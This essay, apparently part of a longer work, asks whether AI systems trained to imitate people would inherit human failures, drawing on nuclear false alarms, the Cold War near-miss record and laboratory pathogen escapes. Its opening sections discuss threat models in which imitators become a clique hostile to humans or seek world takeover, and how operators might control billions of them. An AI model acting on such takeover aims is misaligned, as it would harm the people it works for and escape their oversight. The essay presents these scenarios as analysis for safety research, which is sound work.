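In one of his examples, a player discovers that apparently sentient creatures have evolved by accident inside a computer game. Moral intuitions from ordinary life give little guidance on whether she may shut the game down, or whether the answer depends on her saving it first, on her ever intending to resume it, or on identical creatures living in other copies of the game. Always keeping the game running is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do far more good elsewhere.

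One reader argued that Dai had the danger backward, because careful reflection leads people to theories that require killing a whole class of people, and gut feeling stops them. Dai then suggested that instinct and reasoning are best seen as safety checks on each other. But he pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe, and gave Nazism and cults as possible examples.

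If people have these problems, a faithful imitator has them too. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* wrote that humans are "reasonably benign" when they do not have much power compared to others. He expected that copies of them with far greater computing power would quickly become a clique hostile to actual humans. Another commenter noted that being an imitator is an unfamiliar situation. The system has to plan knowing that it can copy itself, think faster with more computing power and never be hugged. No demonstrator has shown it how a person behaves under those conditions.

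Dai's case is largely an analogy between people and machine learning systems. He doesn't estimate how often decent people would fail, and he has said he would like to see empirical evidence of how serious the problem is. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, saying that, given humanity's moral track record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it. But they say this in passing, while making a different argument. Their claim also concerns preferences, whereas an imitator copies behavior, and a person may prefer something terrible without ever acting on it.

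### Cohen's reply

In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked whether imitators that managed other imitators might develop ambitions to take over the world. Cohen agreed that this was worth thinking about, but he considered the worry "pretty minor" compared with the standard risks from AI, where he thought catastrophe was the default. If the demonstrators were well-adjusted, he did not think everyone would die, however strange their circumstances became.

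In the version they were discussing, the system lets real people choose the next action whenever it expects to learn enough from their choice. He also proposed checking whether those people try to take over the world or wonder whether they are real. If they don't, an accurate imitator shouldn't either.

This test is good at revealing a bad copy. It helps less if the demonstrators would behave badly in the new situation, because a faithful imitator would too, and the operators might find out only when it happened. Cohen's claim about well-adjusted people is again about extinction, so even if he is right, such people might still start a war or set up a lasting tyranny.

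Cohen thought that operators could keep even billions of imitators under control, because they could reward and punish them almost for free and decide what information reached them. He compared this arrangement to a dictator's dream, and added that people have historically kept power over vast numbers of others. Dai answered that no historical solution had been very robust, and that trying to establish a single world power could start a war the operators might not win. He also worried that running such a system could corrupt the operators' values. Even perfectly obedient imitators would therefore leave the human safety problem unsolved among the people in charge of them. Dai was still willing to include the proposal in a portfolio of approaches, since he was pessimistic about all of them and this one did not seem especially bad by comparison.

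Cohen's case depends heavily on what we compare imitators with. Cohen and Hutter end their paper by contrasting imitators with reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They recommend that regulators restrict the dangerous agents without burdening imitators too heavily. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* is similarly hopeful, arguing that a faithful simulation of a person would deserve trust even as faster computers made it an effectively superhuman researcher. Dai's objection applies here because the person earned that trust at human speed and with human powers.

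If the choice is between an imitator and a powerful reinforcement learning agent that will do anything for reward, Cohen is probably right to prefer the imitator, because even badly corrupted people usually want other people to exist. But a government deciding who should answer a missile warning could also leave the decision with the officers who already make it. To justify replacing them, it would need to know how the imitator compares with those officers, which it can't learn by comparing the imitator with a reinforcement learning agent.

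## How close have people come to accidental nuclear war?

We can check the safe-demonstrator assumption against the record of the officers who handle nuclear alarms. Nuclear-armed states have never fired nuclear weapons at one another. But they have had near-misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. What we can learn from these events depends on how close they came to catastrophe, and historians disagree about that in most cases.

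### A captain who thought the war had started

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, US ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59. They dropped practice depth charges, which only make a loud bang, to signal it to surface. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, one destroyer's crew resented using such mild charges and stuffed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes, which kept the pins down until the tubes fell apart near the submarine's hull.

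That night B-59 had to come up to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) has translated the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He described planes passing 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed up, he could not understand what was happening.

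Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said Savitsky thought the war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

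Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, remembered the events in a different order. In his version, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all" while the submarine was still underwater. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his 1997 account left out his own role and said almost nothing about nuclear weapons.

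So it is hard to say how close Savitsky came. According to the Archive, two other officers would have had to confirm his order. But Arkhipov pointed out that once the submarine had dived, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. The crew would have assumed they were at war, and in war the captain had authority to use his weapons. Arkhipov happened to be on this submarine rather than one of the other three. Although both men were experienced Soviet officers, a copy of Savitsky would have carried very different risks that night from a copy of Arkhipov.

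### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an inquiry by Congress's auditors, also blamed test data in the live computers. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate facility, at a cost of $16 million.

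Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Missile crews went on their highest alert, and bomber crews boarded their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. But records that the National Security Archive published later show that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way.

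The next serious false alarm came on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., displays at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980), the two US senators who investigated, explained the cause in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check the lines. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

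SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

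One of these two alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, later told his colleague Robert Gates that his military assistant, William Odom, had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was one minute from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

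Gates's story has long been linked to the November alarm, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) moved it to 3 June 1980 after new documents came out. The story's figure of 2,200 looks consistent with a faulty chip that turned zeros into 2s, but its figure of 250 does not. Kimball also attributes the June alarm to simulation software, which contradicts the findings of Senators Hart and Goldwater. If the new date is right, the duty officers dismissed the data within minutes on the same night that Brzezinski, the president's adviser, was preparing to recommend retaliation. Hart and Goldwater do not mention Brzezinski, and they wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war.

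### Two Soviet decisions in September 1983

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the airliner had strayed off course into Soviet airspace, where radar operators were tracking a US spy plane with a similar shape. When the two planes crossed paths on the radar, the operators lost the spy plane and began tracking the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which should have raised doubts, but nobody on the ground reacted, and he received the order to fire.

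On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center for the Soviet early-warning satellites, in place of a sick colleague. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov suspicious because he did not think the rating could be that high under the conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check.

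Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were 50/50. He reported it as a false alarm. No radar had confirmed the missiles, and he did not expect a first strike to consist of five missiles from a single base. He also had a gut feeling that the Americans would not attack like this. Sunlight reflecting onto the satellite's sensors had in fact caused the alarm. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair thought he was less inclined than others to accept a computer's assessment as final.

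The popular claim that Petrov saved the world probably overstates what depended on him. Historians disagree about whether the satellite system sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, but at least three levels of command stood between his post and any decision. Chatham House reports that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch only once it was under attack, not on a warning alone. If so, a confirmed alarm would at most have led to a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. But even that would have been dangerous in 1983. A once-secret report to the US president, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" that year.

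In September 1983, the Soviet Air Defense Forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 civilians. Less than four weeks later, Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the same branch, correctly judged that a missile warning was a false alarm. Both decisions required people to interpret doubtful data under pressure. Petrov's is often used as evidence that people can be trusted to recognize a false alarm, while the shootdown is missing from most lists of nuclear near-misses because it involved no nuclear weapons. An AI trained to imitate Soviet air defense officers would have learned from both decisions.

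### A research rocket and a suitcase

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators. To them, the rocket looked like an American missile launched from a submarine. They had reason to worry about even a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their radars before a larger attack.

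A day later, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) describes differing interpretations of this. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases, and that it was over in minutes.

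Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the incident about 3 out of 10. He thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin, and he found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the following day. Yeltsin had a motive, since the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak. The early-warning forces had one too, because they were trying to avoid a takeover by another branch of the military. Podvig added that the Russian system would not launch in response to a single missile and normally waits for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

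Podvig's view seems closer to the truth. The more dramatic accounts rely heavily on Yeltsin's own statement, and the claim that his commanders advised him to launch is qualified with "we believe" and attributed to no named witness. But Podvig relied on his knowledge of the system and conversations with people who worked in it, so the question is not settled.

### A real missile

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August it dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures.

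In the American and Soviet false alarms, people could find out that no missiles were coming by checking one sensor against another. That would not have helped Pakistan, because the missile was real. Pakistan's officers had only minutes to judge what India intended, and India had given no warning. A single missile in a quiet week made little sense as an attack, and Pakistan did not fire back. The same missile would have been much harder to dismiss during a border war.

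### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 alarms that "the total system worked properly", because people recognized the computer's mistake. High-reliability theorists take a similar view of near-misses, treating every false alarm that people catch as a test the organization has passed. These theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. The researchers credited this record to backup systems, constant training, and leaders who put safety first and learn from mistakes.

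The American figures give this reading some support. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four cases led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior commanders (GAO counts a fifth, on 6 June). As of October 1980, no case had ever led to a missile attack conference, the stage that includes the president. NORAD also learned from its mistakes. It launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980. After the June alarms, it stopped formatting its line checks like real warnings, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the sensors before alerting crews.

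Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that when the system is also tightly linked, the effects spread before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards doesn't solve this, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

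The June alarms fit this theory well. The dummy message that carried the false warning was itself a safeguard, meant to show that the lines were open. The second alarm came from the attempt to diagnose the first. The airborne command post took off after the all-clear because its crew was following the procedure for a threat conference.

Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise in the Pacific included four missile launches. One missile seemed at first to be heading for the United States, which led to one of the four threat conferences.

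Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by what he called complacency. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained secretly to Carter about the November alarm, and Shulman thought the American reply was insulting. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

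Brown's confidence also depends on what people do in the few minutes they have to respond. In October 1979, radar detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit, and Odom got a call at four in the morning reporting it as a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

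It is hard to test which reading is right, because a high-reliability theorist can count any near-miss as a success and Sagan can count it as a warning. The two readings differ mainly on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose three people must each approve a launch, and each would wrongly approve one false alarm in 100 (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, all three will approve one false alarm in a million. But if something misleads all three at once in one false alarm out of 1,000, such as a crisis in which everyone already expects an attack, the overall risk is at least one in 1,000. Mistakes that several decision-makers make together because of a shared cause are called correlated errors.

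Most of these alarms happened when nobody expected war, so people had good reason to doubt them. The high-reliability view fits these cases fairly well. There is much less evidence about how people handle alarms in a crisis, and it is more worrying. On B-59, the rule that two other officers must confirm an order offered less protection than it seems, since all three officers were in the same submarine under the same pressure. Sagan's view seems the safer guide to how people will act in a crisis.

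### What 77 years without a nuclear exchange can tell us

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By 2026, the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear-armed states and no nuclear exchange between them. If the risk is *p* per year, the probability of such a run is

(1 − *p*)^77.

This is 5% when *p* is about 3.8%, so at 95% confidence, the record is compatible with any annual risk from zero to about 3.8%.

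We can get a single best estimate from Laplace's rule of succession. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear exchange and one without, which gives a chance of 1/79, or about 1.3%, for the coming year. If the rule is right, the chance of at least one exchange in the next 77 years is about 50%. But the rule assumes that every risk from 0% to 100% per year was equally plausible before we looked at the record. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high risks, which cuts the estimate to about 0.6%.

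Both calculations assume the same risk every year, though 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. They also include deliberate attacks and small exchanges, so the risk of an accidental, civilization-ending war should be lower.

We can also estimate the risk of accidental war by multiplying the number of serious alarms per year by the chance that nobody recognizes a false one in time, and then by the chance that leaders respond by launching. The four threat conferences in 18 months come to about 2.7 a year. If officials fail to catch one false alarm in 100, and leaders then launch one time in 10, the risk is about 0.27% per year. If those chances are instead one in 1,000 and one in 100, the risk is about 0.003%. Both pairs of chances are invented, and nothing in the record rules out either. Four alarms without a launch rule out, at 95% confidence, only a launch chance above about 53% per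 alarm.

Counting more alarms doesn't do much to lower the upper limit on the annual risk. If serious alarms had continued at about 2.7 a year for all 77 years, there would have been about 205 of them, and the upper limit would fall to about 1.5% per alarm. But at that rate, 1.5% per alarm is still almost 4% per year. To lower the annual limit, we need to know how close the alarms came to causing a launch, which historians dispute.

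Cohen and Hutter remark that people keep most truly devastating events below a 1% chance. That may well be true, but 77 years without a nuclear exchange can't show it, because even at a risk of 1% per year, we would have a 46% chance of seeing such a record. The record is even further from establishing the tiny probabilities at which their main safety theorem becomes useful. To establish a risk below one in a million per year from a clean record alone, we would need about 3 million years of it. Similarly, if an imitator replaced the officers, a decade without a disaster would be very weak evidence that it was as safe as they were.

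### Can survivors trust their own record?

A nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back, so anyone who does look back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that it leads us to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing. On the strongest version of the argument, our survival so far is not evidence that the risk was low.

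Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 of them, the risk of a war that kills everyone is 0.1% per year, and on the other 500 it is 3.8%. After 77 years, about 463 of the safer planets still have people on them, but only about 25 of the more dangerous ones do. The survivors on all 488 planets see the same record of 77 years without such a war. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow conclude from this that survivors can't use the record to work out which kind of planet they live on.

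But only about 5% of the surviving planets are dangerous, compared with half at the start. A survivor who knows nothing else should therefore think it fairly likely that hers is one of the safer ones, as ordinary statistics would also suggest. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas also rejects the idea that the anthropic shadow biases our estimates. The argument depends on whether the survivor should treat her own existence as something that might not have happened. If she assumes she would exist whatever the risk was, her survival is no evidence about the risk. That seems a strange assumption, since most of the dangerous planets have no survivors.

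The effect is also weaker for nuclear war than for an event certain to cause extinction. Even a very large nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors who knew what had happened, so we can learn something from the fact that nobody remembers one.

Survivorship bias affects near-misses even less, because people live through them. If the risk were 3.8% per year and we had simply been lucky, we would probably find many cases in which one different decision would have led to a launch. If the risk were 0.1%, we should find mostly alarms like the one in June 1980, which duty officers dismissed within minutes. Our history contains many such alarms and at least one event, on the submarine B-59, that may have come much closer to a launch.

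## How often have laboratories let dangerous pathogens escape?

Nobody has started a nuclear war by accident, so we have to judge that risk mostly from near-misses. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have had many real accidents, some of them fatal, so their record is more direct evidence of how often trained people fail at careful work.

A laboratory worker who catches a disease usually passes it to nobody. Sometimes the pathogen escapes, reaching people or animals outside the laboratory. The danger to civilization comes from escapes that become outbreaks, in which victims infect others.

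### From a needle to an outbreak

In 2004, Antonina Presnyakova, a researcher at Russia's Vector laboratory, died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) also describes the death of Malcolm Casadaban, who caught plague at the University of Chicago in 2009. The university blamed careless use of gloves and coats, but his colleagues disagreed, and nobody has established how he caught it. Doctors gave preventive drugs to 92 of his contacts, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. Two years later, the same Chicago laboratory had a case of anthrax.

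In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She did not work with pathogens, but her workplace was one floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. She seems never to have entered the laboratory, and how the virus reached her is still uncertain.

In 1979, workers at a secret Soviet anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged exhaust filter, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over the neighborhood. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the Soviet figure of 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105. The KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so most victims lived or worked within 4 kilometers of the plant.

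Foot-and-mouth disease spreads much more easily, though it rarely affects people. In 2007 the virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, shared by a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer. A damaged pipe leaked contaminated wastewater into the ground, and vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The institute and the manufacturer blamed each other for the outbreak, which cost about £200 million.

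The clearest cases of human disease spreading from a laboratory involve SARS, the coronavirus illness that caused an international epidemic in early 2003. That August, a student in Singapore caught it while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with the SARS virus. In December, a scientist in Taiwan who was in a hurry to travel cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to a conference while infected. Neither is known to have infected anyone else.

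In early 2004, four people at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS independently. One of them, a graduate student who did not work with the virus, took a train home while ill. Her mother, who cared for her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it and infected five more people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak ended after 11 cases.

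### The influenza of 1977

At least one pandemic probably began with research. In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China, then in the Soviet Union, and later almost everywhere. H1N1 had disappeared from people about twenty years earlier. Influenza viruses change constantly, but this one closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950, as it would if it had been kept in a freezer. It infected millions, mostly people too young to have been exposed to the older strains. The illness was generally mild, and estimates of deaths vary widely.

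Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, but leave open whether it came from an attack, a laboratory accident or a live vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues think it was probably an imperfectly weakened vaccine strain. Some samples had a trait typical of such strains, and researchers were working on live influenza vaccines at the time.

If a vaccine trial was the source, researchers gave people the virus on purpose because they wrongly believed it was safe, and no barrier failed. An AI system that faithfully imitated those researchers would probably have approved the trial too.

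Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect Cold War cooperation. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009, more than thirty years after the event.

A similar mistake caused no infections. In 2004 and 2005, a company sent thousands of laboratories test kits that should have contained a harmless influenza strain but instead contained the strain behind the 1957 pandemic, to which many younger people had no immunity.

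The origin of Covid-19 remains unresolved. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation. The group cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it requested.

### What the counts include

Manheim and Lewis list 71 events between 1975 and 2016, including a few deliberate attacks. They looked only at pathogens that could serve as weapons or that require similar safeguards. Their search was not systematic, and they describe the result as an underestimate even for the United States, where most of the known events took place. An earlier review of medical papers had found just three of the 71. Many of the others are public only because the Sunshine Project, a now-defunct group, requested records from American universities. Its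 requests covered 2003 to 2006, which partly explains the cluster of known accidents in those years.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections of laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. Half of the infections were with a single type of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 came from one outbreak linked to American teaching and clinical laboratories. We can therefore learn little from the total about pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

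A later search by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections in research and clinical laboratories* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reports about 11,900 infections between 1974 and 2024.

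Most of the difference comes from one accident. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria into the surrounding area. Health officials eventually reported 10,528 infections and no deaths. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues counted every one as a laboratory-acquired infection, while Blacksell and colleagues counted Lanzhou as a single escape. China has 89% of the world's infections in the longer survey but 4% of the incidents, and the United States has the most incidents, with 37.5%.

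### Why nobody knows the rate

Workers who report an accident may get the blame, and their laboratory may lose its funding, so some accidents stay hidden. Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous survey in Belgium that gives some idea of how many. It covered 2007 to 2012 and found 74 to 95 laboratory infections beyond the three that had become public, including 19 to 26 with fairly dangerous pathogens such as tuberculosis and rabies. If Belgium is typical, there may be 25 or more unknown infections for every known one. Severe outbreaks are harder to hide, although a government can conceal the cause of one for years, as happened with Sverdlovsk.

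To turn a count into a rate, we also need the number of laboratory-years. Ten laboratories operating for one year make ten laboratory-years, as does one laboratory operating for ten. Researchers handle many dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) puts the number of level 3 facilities in the thousands but says there is no official worldwide figure. An estimated rate will be too low if it misses accidents and too high if it misses laboratories, so we can't always tell which way it is wrong.

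Canada is an exception, because it licenses its laboratories and requires them to report. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022, in which a worker came into contact with a pathogen, whether or not an infection followed. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* reports just over 1,000 licensed facilities. If that number was stable, there was about one exposure for every 19 facility-years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, or about one for every 670 facility-years. Six of the nine involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, so even good national data contain very few cases with more dangerous pathogens.

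### Two estimates from the same accidents

The sharpest dispute about these rates concerns experiments on bird flu. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, was studying how these viruses can spread through the air between ferrets, a rough model for people. Critics feared that a virus altered in such experiments could escape and cause a pandemic. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for this kind of work. In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby argued for a halt until there was a credible way to assess the risk. Fouchier replied with his own calculation in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015).

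Both sides began with American reports from 2004 to 2010. Laboratories with access to the most tightly regulated pathogens reported 11 infections, four of them at biosafety level 3, over 2,044 laboratory-years and 70,000 person-years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 4 in 2,044 per laboratory-year | Below 1 in 70,000 per person-year, because none of the 11 infections involved a virus |
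| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | No adjustment | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.35 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Multiply by 0.2 |
| Number of workers | Already included | Multiply by 10 |
| **Infection, per laboratory-year** | **0.2%** | **Below 1 in a million** |
| The infected worker spreads the virus | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% |
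| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| The altered virus spreads less easily | No adjustment | Divide by 2 |
| **Infection that spreads, per laboratory-year** | **About 0.01% to 0.1%** | **Below 1 in 33 billion** |

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated how many people would die. If a pandemic infected 24% of 7 billion people and killed 1% of those infected, about 17 million would die. If it infected 38% and killed 60% of those infected, about 1.6 billion would die. With rounding, their *Erratum* (2015) gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier considered such tolls unrealistic because the viruses had adapted to ferrets rather than people, and because the 60% death rate came from confirmed cases of bird flu, which leave out people who were only mildly ill.

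The two estimates of the chance of spread differ by a factor of about 40 million. A factor of 2,000 comes from the chance of infection and a factor of 20,000 from what happens afterward. Hardly any of this gap comes from the accident data. Fouchier, for example, assumes that special cabinets and training reduce the risk by a factor of 10, but concedes that nobody has measured their effect.

Fouchier was right that an average across laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. But he multiplies the risks as if the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and Manheim and Lewis cite a review that found no apparent direct cause for most laboratory infections. By Fouchier's figures, an unnoticed exposure is 500 times as likely to lead to spread as a noticed one, because the worker gets neither the drug nor the quarantine.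 If one dangerous exposure in ten goes unnoticed, his final risk estimate rises about fiftyfold.

That would still be a tiny risk, but the calculation also leaves out whole routes of escape. It covers a worker who catches the virus under study and carries it out, but not a cracked drain or a mislabeled sample. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation misses something important, and that the risk is then 0.01% per year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million per year, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. No laboratory can support a claim of one failure in 33 billion years by multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards whose weaknesses it knows.

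Lipsitch and Inglesby's weakest estimate is the chance that a laboratory infection spreads, which they put at 5% to 60%. None of the 11 American infections spread, but that is weak evidence that the range is too high, because *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* identifies them as brucellosis, tularemia and a fungal disease, which rarely if ever pass between people. SARS is a better comparison. Six laboratory workers caught it in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and one of them started a chain of infection that ended after seven further infections. One in six is within the range, but six cases are too few to narrow it.

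Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate seems to fit the evidence much better for an ordinary biosafety level 3 laboratory working with a transmissible virus. A specially built laboratory could well be hundreds of times safer, but nobody has the data to show it.

Fouchier also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a risk of roughly 3% per year, which he thought far exceeded any risk from laboratories. Whether it does depends on how many laboratories do the work. At an annual risk of 0.1% each, ten laboratories would add about 1% per year, and 100 would add almost 10%. Imitators could raise the total further if cheaper research led to more dangerous experiments.

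The US government lifted its pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing such experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

### Which mistakes would an imitator copy?

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors and 7% to needle injuries. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and without it the share attributed to procedural errors falls to about 41%. Of the 16 escapes, ten involved procedural errors, one involved an engineering failure, and the other five have no reported cause.

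"Procedural error" includes a worker's clumsy technique, but also inadequate training, which is usually management's fault. In Singapore, investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and a student with too little training. Staff at the laboratory in Taiwan worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. At Pirbright, people had known about the damaged pipes before the leak but had not repaired them.

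An AI system that only plans and supervises experiments can't prick itself with a needle, but it could still postpone a repair or trust an untested disinfectant if the people it imitates did. It wouldn't get tired, but if its training records don't show how long each person had been awake, it can't tell which mistakes came from exhaustion and may make them at any hour.

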